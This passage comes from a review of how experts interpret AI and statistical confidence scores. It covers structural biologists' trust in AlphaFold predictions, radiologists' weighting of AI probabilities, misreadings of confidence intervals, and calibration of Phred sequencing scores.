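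Reporting the scores also doesn't guarantee that readers will understand them. Moorad and colleagues published PAE plots with their models and explained what the colours meant, as the guidelines recommend, but their statement about "higher PAE scores" is in the same paragraph as that explanation.

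## What structural biologists say and do about the predictions

Mistakes in published papers show that some scientists misunderstand AlphaFold's scores, but they don't show whether specialists in general trust predictions too much. Better evidence on trust comes from a survey of structural biologists and several studies of what they have deposited in the PDB since 2021. This evidence suggests that most of them are unwilling to let a prediction replace an experiment, though it doesn't show whether they can interpret a score.

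### A survey about skipping experiments

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, study AlphaFold 2's effect on structural biology. A later version of their paper adds a survey of structural biologists. *What Was AlphaFold?* quotes this survey and comes from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, which belongs to a branch of an American professors' association and is very critical of AI companies. One question was "Do you trust AlphaFold2 or other protein structure predictions enough to skip experimental validation?" Of the respondents, 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and 6% said always or most of the time. The other 23% presumably answered something in between.

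The post does not give the number of respondents or the response rate, so the precision of these figures is unclear. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the 71% who answered "never" or "usually not" would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which would still leave a clear majority. But biologists with strong opinions about AlphaFold may have been more likely to reply.

The question sets a high bar for trust because it asks about skipping experiments. A crystallographer who starts every project from an AlphaFold model but always collects data as well could honestly answer "never". Later in its post, the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project leaves out the part about skipping experiments and says that only 6% always or usually trust AlphaFold's findings.

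The answers also measure trust rather than understanding. Someone who mistakes a high PAE for a good score could answer "never", and so could someone who reads every PAE plot correctly. A biologist who answers "most of the time" may need only the overall fold of proteins that score above 90, and skipping the experiment is often reasonable then. Whether to trust a prediction depends on its scores and on what the biologist wants to conclude from it, but the question doesn't specify either.

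Structural biologists may also have reasons for caution that have little to do with accuracy. They trained to solve structures, and Hill and Stein acknowledge that structural biologists might keep doing so after new structures stop being useful. Others may be reacting to hype. The Biophysical Society's *What is the post AlphaFold era* (2026), an informal blog post about the society's annual meeting, lists "Don't trust it" as one of three common attitudes and expresses sympathy for it, because the media had claimed that the protein structure problem was solved.

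### Experiments since 2021

Hill and Stein found that the rate at which specialists deposited new structures did not fall after the AlphaFold database opened in July 2021. It should have fallen if specialists treated confident predictions as equal to experiments. The study covered 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-identical batches and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of that period used data collected after the database opened, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers on new structures at about the same rate.

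Hill and Stein checked whether biologists had instead kept up the number of experiments but moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. They looked up the average pLDDT of the AlphaFold model for each newly solved structure. This score fell by only about one point after the release, a small change compared with its standard deviation of more than ten. Half of the structures had a model that scored above 89.

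These numbers are weaker evidence of caution than they seem, because few of the experiments were designed to check a prediction. The typical new structure was of a protein 95% identical in sequence to one already in the PDB. A laboratory that solves the structure of a familiar enzyme again, this time bound to a new drug, wants to see the drug and would probably have done the experiment whatever it thought of AlphaFold.

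Crystallographers check AlphaFold models when they use them for molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they needed an experimental structure of a similar protein, and they used the method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no such relative. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. Among structures solved by molecular replacement that list a starting model, more than half of those for proteins without a solved relative now list one from AlphaFold, compared with about 10% of the others.

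### Whether AlphaFold users produce worse structures

A crystallographer who trusts the starting model too much might leave its errors in the final structure. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) looked for signs of this in the whole PDB. They counted a structure as AI-assisted if its paper cites AlphaFold 2, which was true of 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. This measure is rough, since some authors cite AlphaFold as background and others use it without citing it.

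They judged quality by R-free, which measures how badly a finished model disagrees with a small part of the diffraction data that the crystallographer set aside while building the model. Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold had a higher R-free on average, which makes it look as if using AlphaFold made the structures worse.

But those structures also came from lower-resolution diffraction data. Resolution depends mainly on the crystal and the imaging, and AlphaFold can't make a crystal worse. When Sun and colleagues compared structures of equal resolution, the difference in R-free disappeared (P = 0.98). The likely explanation is that crystallographers use AlphaFold more on difficult proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a similar pattern. Researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers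 and covered more unusual proteins, but their structures had lower resolution.

This is good evidence against widespread careless use of starting models. It can't rule out small mistakes, because R-free covers the whole structure. Two or three side chains left where AlphaFold put them would barely change R-free, even if they lined the pocket a drug designer cares about.

### New proteins and high pLDDT

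Sun and colleagues also asked whether AlphaFold changed which proteins people study. They sorted the proteins in the PDB into groups whose sequences are at least 70% identical and called a structure novel if its group had no structure more than a year old. To stop large batches from dominating, they treated everything one team deposited on one day as a single project and averaged the projects' shares of novel structures.

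The share of novel work had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it held steady after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024, it was 4.4 points above where the old trend would have put it. Nearly all of that gap comes from the end of the decline, since three and a half years at 1.2 points a year would have lowered the share by 4.2 points.

The change was concentrated in proteins with a pLDDT of at least 70 and largely absent below that. It was also concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold. These papers had 38% more novel proteins than other papers from the same period. Sun and colleagues conclude that structural biologists choose new proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions have high confidence scores.

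They may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if nobody looked at pLDDT. A model with a high score is usually accurate, and an accurate model makes molecular replacement work. A laboratory that tried AlphaFold models on every difficult crystal in its freezer would succeed mostly with the high-scoring ones, and only successes reach the PDB. (The paper describes values above 70 as "often considered comparable to experimental accuracy", which overstates them, but nothing in the analysis depends on this, because the cut-off only divides the sample.)

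### Why two studies of the PDB disagree

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used the same archive and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about novelty. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated coverage, the share of residues that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. They compared how deposits changed after the release for proteins with higher and lower coverage. Because coverage isn't random, they allowed for the possibility that deposits were already changing differently for proteins with, say, more known relatives.

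By one estimate, AlphaFold raised deposits by 41% for a fully covered protein. Follow-up structures of proteins already in the PDB rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. Those first structures tended to be of proteins close to ones already solved.

The 41% is the gap between well-covered and poorly covered proteins, so it is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. For example, if each group had 100 deposits a year before AlphaFold, and the well-covered group then rose to 117 while the poorly covered group fell to 83, the total would still be 200, but the well-covered group would have 41% more deposits than the other.

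The results on novelty are harder to reconcile. Suppose that, without AlphaFold, 64 of every 100 deposits on fully covered proteins would have been follow-ups and 36 would have been first structures. A 64% rise in follow-ups would bring them to 105. If first structures stayed at 36, the total would be 141, which matches the overall rise of 41%. First structures would then make up 26% of deposits instead of 36%. Yet Sun and colleagues found that the share of novel work stopped falling for exactly this kind of protein.

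The two studies differ in at least three ways.

| | Sun and colleagues | Mohnen and Gans |
|---|---|---|
| New means | no structure more than a year old in the same group of similar proteins | no earlier structure of the same protein |
| Quantity measured | share of each project that is new | rate of first structures |
| Main comparison | the trend before AlphaFold 2 | proteins with less confident predictions |

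The two definitions can produce different counts for the same laboratory. Suppose it solves the structure of a completely new protein in January and deposits a structure of the same protein with a drug bound in June. Sun and colleagues count both structures as novel, while Mohnen and Gans count the second as a follow-up. If AlphaFold makes quick follow-ups easier, Sun and colleagues' method will record some of them as exploration.

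Anything that encouraged work on all kinds of new proteins after 2021, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic, would look like an effect of AlphaFold in a comparison with the earlier trend. Sun and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out. Comparing proteins with each other removes such shared changes, but it would also remove a real effect of AlphaFold if the tool made biologists more willing to study new proteins in general.

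These differences may not explain all of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues also compare confident predictions with less confident ones when they divide proteins by pLDDT, yet their result is still in the opposite direction. Mohnen and Gans also report fewer structures that are the first in their group of related proteins, and fewer new folds. Their adjustments for earlier trends could explain some of the remaining disagreement, but the effect on novelty is still unsettled.

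The dispute matters less to the question of whether specialists trust AlphaFold too much. Neither study found that biologists had stopped experimenting on confidently predicted proteins, as they would if they thought a high pLDDT made an experiment pointless. Mohnen and Gans found that biologists did more of these experiments, and that the structures that increased most were of proteins in new conformations and proteins bound to other molecules. As a group, structural biologists use their extra experiments to study things that a high pLDDT doesn't cover.

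### Where specialists do accept a prediction

Some evidence suggests that specialists let the best predictions replace experiments. Hill and Stein summarize a 2026 working paper by Jerry Qian, *AI in the Lab*, which found that within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists moved away from those with an average pLDDT above 90, especially when few other researchers were likely to use the structure.

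This can be true even though the average pLDDT of newly solved proteins hardly changed. If biologists avoid the best-predicted proteins in each class but work more on classes that AlphaFold predicts well, the two shifts can cancel out in the average. It is harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans, who found more deposits on well-covered proteins. The two papers measure prediction quality differently and compare different sets of proteins. Laboratories may also be skipping routine structures of well-predicted proteins while doing more detailed work on others.

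Researchers can skip those experiments without over-trusting the predictions. Determining a structure experimentally can cost $100,000 or more, and if few people will use the structure, an excellent prediction may be good enough. Skipping the experiment would be a mistake if someone later relied on one of the details that even high-scoring predictions get wrong, but deposits don't show how often that happens.

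Overall, the evidence is against the claim that structural biologists generally trust AlphaFold too much. Most say they wouldn't skip validation, and they have continued to run experiments. When they do seem to rely on predictions, they do so for proteins with very high confidence scores whose structures are in little demand.

### Biologists who never solve a structure

These findings can't be extended to the much larger group of people who use predictions without solving structures. The survey covered only structural biologists, and the PDB includes only the work of people who did an experiment. If a cell biologist looks up a model, believes that two of its domains touch and builds a hypothesis on that, the PDB won't show it.

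Researchers without a new structure of their own probably write most of the papers that use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Sun and colleagues count 87,656 papers reporting structures in the PDB, going back to the 1970s. Even if every one of those had used AlphaFold, they would make up only 40% of the 218,000. Some of the 218,000 may use a tool built on AlphaFold rather than AlphaFold itself, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

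They are also turning to proteins whose structures nobody has solved by experiment. Hill and Stein followed research on 546,646 well-documented proteins, 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. They counted papers on subjects such as a protein's function or its role in disease, and excluded papers that report structures. After AlphaFold's release, papers on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 2024 the increase was 35% to 40%. Researchers who misread a prediction for one of these unsolved proteins have no experimental structure to check it against.

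Many of these researchers do test what they infer. Hill and Stein describe a laboratory that studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognizes sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led them to suspect that three sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer. One of the three, Tmem81, had no known role in reproduction and no experimental structure. The team confirmed the idea with further experiments and published it in *Cell*. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), the laboratory lacked the expertise to determine the structure itself.

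But success stories like this don't show how many predictions misled someone first. Curators also screened the papers in Hill and Stein's count for strong evidence, so the sample probably leaves out a lot of careless work.

Drug researchers don't seem to have rushed to test molecules on newly predicted proteins. Hill and Stein compared published binding measurements for solved and unsolved proteins and found a difference of 2% after AlphaFold, but the plausible range is from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Companies also keep many of their measurements private. The result is little evidence of whether chemists who do use a predicted pocket check its confidence scores first.

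### The missing comprehension test

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tested comprehension directly, by giving biologists a predicted structure with its scores and asking what they could conclude from it. Trust, deposits and citations are only indirect evidence of comprehension. *Validation and impact*, a unit of EMBL-EBI's AlphaFold course, says learners will be able to describe how to use confidence scores to assess a prediction. Describing how to use the scores is easier than applying them to an unfamiliar protein, and a course would be a convenient place to test both.

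A useful test would include both conclusions that the scores support and conclusions that they don't. Participants might see two models that each show a pair of domains side by side, one with low PAE between the domains and one with high PAE, and say for each whether the contact is likely to be real. Someone who trusted every prediction, or distrusted every prediction, would get one of the two right. Only a participant who used PAE correctly would get both right, except by luck.

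The test should also show some participants only the coloured structure and others both the structure and the PAE plot. People who still believe in the false contact after seeing the plot have misread it, but if only those without the plot believe in the contact, the problem is that the display leaves out the plot. Comparing structural biologists with cell biologists and chemists would show whether the specialists' caution comes with better understanding or just reflects a preference for experiments.

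## Experiments on experts who are given uncertain numbers

The experiments that come closest to testing whether experts understand confidence scores are in medicine, where researchers have given doctors an AI's probabilities and measured what the doctors did with them. If researchers show doctors the same kind of case with and without the probability, and know how accurate the probability is, they can tell whether the score was inaccurate or the doctors misread it.

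### Chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. A radiologist saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, or all three. For each possible finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, also gave a separate probability for each finding. It was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use the clinical history.

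Before they could start, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer a set of true-or-false questions correctly. One question was whether a prediction of 80% means that 80 cases out of 100 have the condition. Every participant therefore answered this correctly at least once, though some may have guessed.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to read every case and counted a condition as present if the average probability they gave was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel.

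The participants worked in three groups. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patient cases once, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The last 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. On these, the AI's predictions had an area under the curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Showing the predictions to radiologists did not improve their readings on average. Without the AI, their probabilities differed from the panel's yes-or-no verdict by an average of 0.226. This gap was an estimated 0.003 larger with the AI, with a standard error of 0.004, so an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Access to the patient's clinical history reduced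 the gap by about 4%.

The radiologists' probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their readings got better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range, and the two effects cancelled out.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a small gain in accuracy in the same data, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Martin used a cruder measure that turned each probability into a yes or no, and covered 15 findings instead of two.

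### Comparison with an ideal reader

To find out how much the radiologists could have gained from the AI, Agarwal and colleagues worked out what someone would have concluded by perfectly combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own judgment. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unassisted ones, then compared its answers with what the same radiologist reported after seeing the AI's prediction for the same patient. They could do this only for the 68 radiologists who read each case both with and without the AI's prediction.

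They described the difference with a formula that has two weights. In terms of odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25), it is

reported odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. An ideal reader would give both their own opinion and the AI's evidence a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were d = 0.88 for their own opinion and b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence, which is much too low.

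The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so they were counting some of the evidence twice. An ideal radiologist would consider what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen in the X-ray, but the formula fitted the data best when the likelihood ratio ignored what the radiologist had already seen.

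To see how the errors work, suppose that 15% of patients have the condition, roughly the rate in the study, and that the AI is calibrated. A prediction of 50% then raises the odds from 0.18 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A prediction of 30% has a likelihood ratio of 2.4.

| What the AI adds | Radiologist's own estimate | AI's prediction | Ideal answer | Answer with both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
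| Independent evidence | 30% | 50% | 71% | 43% |
| Nothing, because it responds to the same shadow | 30% | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Reassurance, because shadows like this usually get a higher prediction | 50% | 30% | 25% | 56% |

The first row shows under-weighting alone, since there is no overlap to double count. The radiologist adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but by far too little. In the second row, the radiologist should not adjust their estimate at all. Someone who double counted but gave both sources full weight would get 51%, so under-weighting the AI makes the error smaller.

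In the third row, the radiologist adjusts their estimate in the wrong direction. I assume there that, among patients with this kind of shadow, a prediction of 30% is three times as common in those without the condition as in those with it. The prediction should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate that the patient has the condition. But 30% is twice the rate among all patients, so a radiologist who forgets about the shadow raises the estimate instead.

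Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader whose only mistake is to under-weight the AI's prediction, and who gives their own opinion full weight, never decides worse with the AI than without it. Double counting can make decisions worse, and it did in many cases in the experiment. The table groups the readings by the expected effect of double counting. A negative number means that the AI's prediction brought the reading closer to the panel's verdict.

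| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Observed change | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to almost zero, while the ideal reader's add up to about −0.077, a third of the original error. Because of this missed improvement, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would usually do better to let either the AI or the radiologist decide a case alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a more general model in which the AI's ability and its overlap with the worker's evidence determine whether assistance helps or harms.

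### How firm the two errors are

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for under-weighting. Radiologists' own probabilities may be miscalibrated, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after correcting them. Double counting still fitted best, but the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The corrected analysis fits the data much worse than the original, so it doesn't refute under-weighting. But the size of the under-weighting depends on how the analyst treats the radiologists' probabilities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds under-weighting, in a separate experiment.

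The AI's average effect depends on how the right answer is defined. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists, and its predictions made readings slightly worse. When they kept the panel but used its average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, the predictions made readings slightly better. Under most of these changes, confident predictions still helped and uncertain ones still hurt.

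Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) encountered the same problem in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, a study of 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. AI assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in a public database. The AI had been trained on those labels too, so students who agreed with it on a wrong label got credit. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the 50 images and found 23 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with assistance, a gain that was no longer statistically significant.

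The AI's effect also varied a lot between radiologists, and about 48% improved with it. Martin found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence in their own readings better matched their accuracy gained more. This is plausible, because people need to know when they are likely to be wrong to know when to take advice. But the link was not significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error, so it may depend on the measure.

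### Different ways of showing confidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared showing AI probabilities with giving no AI help. They did not test a diagnosis without a probability, so their experiment can't show whether the number itself helped. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the field, lists only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

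For *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, breast ultrasound images in blocks of ten. The clinicians first worked without the AI, then saw its diagnosis, then its probabilities for healthy, benign and malignant, and then the same probabilities with the suspected tumour marked. The last block added high- and low-confidence areas to the marking. The AI was right 81% of the time.

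Showing clinicians a top probability below 90% lowered their trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with showing a diagnosis without a probability. They also took longer. Their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when the probability was 90% or more, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

This is weak evidence of over-reliance. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was 0.10 points and not significant (p = 0.17). The accuracy results also look odd, because the drop for low-confidence predictions was almost six times as large but far from significant. Every clinician went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences. The more believable result is that low scores made clinicians cautious.

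Other researchers show uncertainty as a map over the image, much as AlphaFold's viewers colour a structure by pLDDT. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), four radiation oncologists corrected an AI's outlines of organs around the prostate. With an uncertainty map, they worked faster and tended to leave the outline alone where the map showed low uncertainty, but the final outlines changed little. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of an AI's outlines. An uncertainty display raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Among the most junior physicians, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7.

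Saving time is useful if the uncertainty map is right. If the map shows low uncertainty where the AI is wrong, a doctor who has learned to skip such areas is less likely to notice the error. Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, because a display that always showed low uncertainty would probably raise trust too.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the shares were 79.7% and 19.8%.

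These radiologists seem to have given the AI too much weight, while those in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave it too little. Both results can be right, because Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong, and giving wrong advice any weight does harm. Their radiologists also saw a single category instead of a probability, and had just watched the AI get ten cases right in a row. Either could have made them trust the AI more, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say which mattered.

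Wrong risk estimates can also worsen doctors' decisions about patient care even when they interpret the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology trainees on breast images with risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' image ratings but led them to make worse management decisions, an effect that a test of image interpretation alone would have missed. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had rated correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

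AI support can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, students and dentists looking for early tooth decay became more confident with AI support, whether they were right or wrong. For students and general dentists, confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Dental radiologists kept a clearer gap between their confidence when right and their confidence when wrong.

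Even the word "confidence" can mislead. Baltay and colleagues' display computed it as |2p − 1|, where p is the AI's probability of arthritis. A probability of 75% therefore appeared as a confidence of 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for a 50% probability of arthritis. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named the confidence level and a heat map of suspicious areas as the most essential features, though one cared about the confidence level "only a little". *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance led pathologists to miss some cancers. It recommends adding confidence measurements, but notes that their effect on training would need a separate, long study.

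### Error bars and confidence intervals

Scientists had trouble with numerical uncertainty long before AI. In 2005, Belia and colleagues found that published researchers had severe misconceptions about how confidence intervals relate to standard error bars, according to Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018). Both kinds of bar look identical on a graph. But when two independent means have equal precision, the difference between them is highly significant if their 95% confidence intervals just touch (p ≈ 0.006) and not significant if their standard error bars just touch (p ≈ 0.16). In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that a graph did not specify which kind of bar it showed.

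In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues tested 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology. The participants read that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They then judged whether six statements about it were true, such as that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. All six were false under the standard definition, in which the 95% describes the method. If many researchers repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean.

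On average, participants accepted more than three of the six statements. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that only about 2% rejected them all and that experience made almost no difference (r = 0.04). Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time. The participants therefore did no better than chance, which could mean that they held firm wrong beliefs or that they were guessing.

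Miller and Ulrich objected to the statements themselves, suggesting that participants might have understood them in a different, correct way, as claims about the whole collection of such intervals. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015) that nothing in the answers suggests this. They also pointed out that one interval belongs to many possible collections, so its 95% doesn't determine how probable this particular result is.

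García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the design could have produced the result, because a questionnaire on which every answer should be "false" can't distinguish people who misunderstand from people who tend to agree. They also argue that accepting some of the statements isn't proof of misunderstanding. They repeated the survey with two correct statements added. Their criticism weakens the claim that researchers hold particular false beliefs, but it does much less to show that researchers understand confidence intervals. The lack of any benefit from experience is still striking.

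### How far this applies to structural biology

Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study spent under three minutes per patient and never learned whether their diagnoses were right. A structural biologist may spend weeks on one protein, can test the prediction, and sees many predictions succeed or fail. These differences should help structural biologists avoid errors, though some kinds more than others.

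Giving experts more time probably helps least. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so the radiologists' errors don't seem to come from haste or low effort. Psychologists also misread confidence intervals, despite having plenty of time to learn what they mean.

Feedback is a better reason for optimism, because a crystallographer who lays an AlphaFold model over a density map finds out within hours which confident residues were wrong. But feedback is selective, since a biologist who dismisses a model for its low score without testing it doesn't find out whether the model was right.

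Repeated use can also change how much people rely on an AI, but the change alone doesn't show whether that reliance is justified. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have just become less willing to overrule it.

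Experts under-weight a prediction only when they have an opinion of their own that they prefer. A crystallographer with data has such an opinion, and the structural biologists who told surveyors they wouldn't skip validation may be giving predictions too little weight in some cases. A cell biologist who looks up a protein whose structure nobody has solved often has no independent idea of its shape, and is more likely to accept the model as it stands.

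Double counting is the error most likely to carry over, because biologists often support an AlphaFold model with evidence that AlphaFold has already used. Suppose a biologist thinks that one in ten candidate pairs of proteins binds, and then finds that residues in one pair have changed together over evolution, which triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. AlphaFold then predicts a confident contact, largely because the same pattern is in its sequence alignment. If the biologist treats the prediction as new evidence and triples the odds again, the probability becomes 50%, when it should have stayed near 25%. Veit and Matczuk's appeal to conserved residues in support of their viral protein model has this weakness.

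An experiment that doesn't depend on sequence data, such as mutating the predicted contact and measuring binding, avoids most of the overlap. Nobody has measured how often biologists double count this way. Agarwal and colleagues' method would work for this. Biologists would estimate the chance of a contact before and after seeing AlphaFold's scores, and experimental structures would replace the panel.

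## Converting scores into probabilities and grades of evidence

Unlike the radiologists, who received probabilities, a biologist who sees an ipTM of 0.8 has to guess how likely the prediction is to be right. Researchers can remove this guesswork by converting scores into values with a definite meaning. DNA sequencers report scores that restate an error rate, a Stockholm team has converted ipTM into the probability that a predicted complex passes a quality test, and clinical geneticists have converted computer scores into grades of evidence. Each conversion works well on data like those used to develop it but can go wrong on other data.

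### Phred scores in DNA sequencing

A sequencer reads DNA in short stretches, and its software decides which of the four bases, A, C, G or T, is at each position. It attaches a Phred score, Q, to every decision:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(P)

P is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. If P is 1 in 100, its logarithm is −2 and Q is 20. If P is 1 in 1,000, Q is 30. Each 10-point increase in Q means P is one-tenth as large.

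Anyone can convert Q back to P and use it to calculate how many errors to expect. A read of 150 bases contains 0.15 errors on average at Q30 and 1.5 at Q20. If errors are independent, 86% of the Q30 reads have no errors, compared with 22% of the Q20 reads.

*Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities* (Ewing and Green, 1998) describes how the program Phred estimated P, the probability that it had called a base wrongly. Sequencers of the time recorded each base as a peak in a trace. Ewing and Green measured four features of the peaks around each base, such as how evenly spaced they were. In reads from DNA of known sequence, they searched for the limits on those features that selected the bases with the lowest error rate. They recorded that rate, removed those bases and repeated the search on the rest. This produced a table of 2,011 lines, which Phred used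 to look up the error probability of each new base.

The scores predicted errors well on new data, including data from other machines, except that high-scoring bases in reads made with dye-terminator chemistry had more errors than predicted. With dye terminators, a peak sometimes almost vanishes and the program reads noise in its place. Nearly all the training reads came from a different chemistry, so the training data contained hardly any such errors and the table couldn't allow for them. Ewing and Green also thought that DNA rich in G and C might need a new table.

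### Why Phred scores need recalibration

Laboratories can check a sequencer's scores against its own output. The Broad Institute's *Generates recalibration table for Base Quality Score Recalibration (BQSR)* describes a widely used program that compares the reads with a reference genome and counts the mismatches. The program groups the bases by batch of reads, reported score, position in the read and neighbouring bases. If bases reported as Q30 in one group mismatch 3 times in 1,000, the program lowers their score to about Q25.

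The program treats every mismatch with the reference as an error, but some mismatches are real genetic differences. It needs a catalogue of positions known to vary so that it can skip them. These catalogues are good for humans but much poorer for most other species.

*A portable recalibration workflow for reference-based variant calling in non-human genomes* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the effects of a poor catalogue.

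| Species | Average reported Q | Average Q after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34.3 | 29.0 |
| Rice | 36.3 | 25.2 |
| Sheep | 34.6 | 24.7 |
| Chickpea | 35.1 | 18.0 |

A score of 18 means that about one chickpea base in 63 is wrong, which is hard to believe when the machines reported similar quality for all four species. When Lee and colleagues deleted 90% of the human catalogue to test its effect, the share of mismatches that the program counted as sequencing errors rose from roughly 31% to 91%. Recalibrating with a poor catalogue can therefore replace scores that are too high with scores that are too low.

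When a species has no trusted catalogue of variants, researchers can build a substitute from the variants found in a first pass over many samples, often about 100. In chickpea, this more than doubled the number of variants found, but without a trusted list it is hard to know how many of the extra 2.3 million are real.

Using the scores without recalibrating them also carries risk. On Lee and colleagues' measure, reported and observed scores for human data differed by 3.3 points, or about a twofold difference in error rate. *Beyond the base pairs* compared two sequencers and found, after recalibration, that both had reported too high a share of high-quality bases.

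### Isotonic calibration of ipTM

Phred scores have always expressed error rates. ipTM instead predicts how similar a predicted structure is to the true one, so anyone converting it into a probability must first choose an event. Sagadinov and colleagues chose three events, a DockQ score of at least 0.23 (acceptable quality), 0.49 (medium) or 0.80 (high). For each event, they estimated the share of predicted structures with a given ipTM that reached the threshold.

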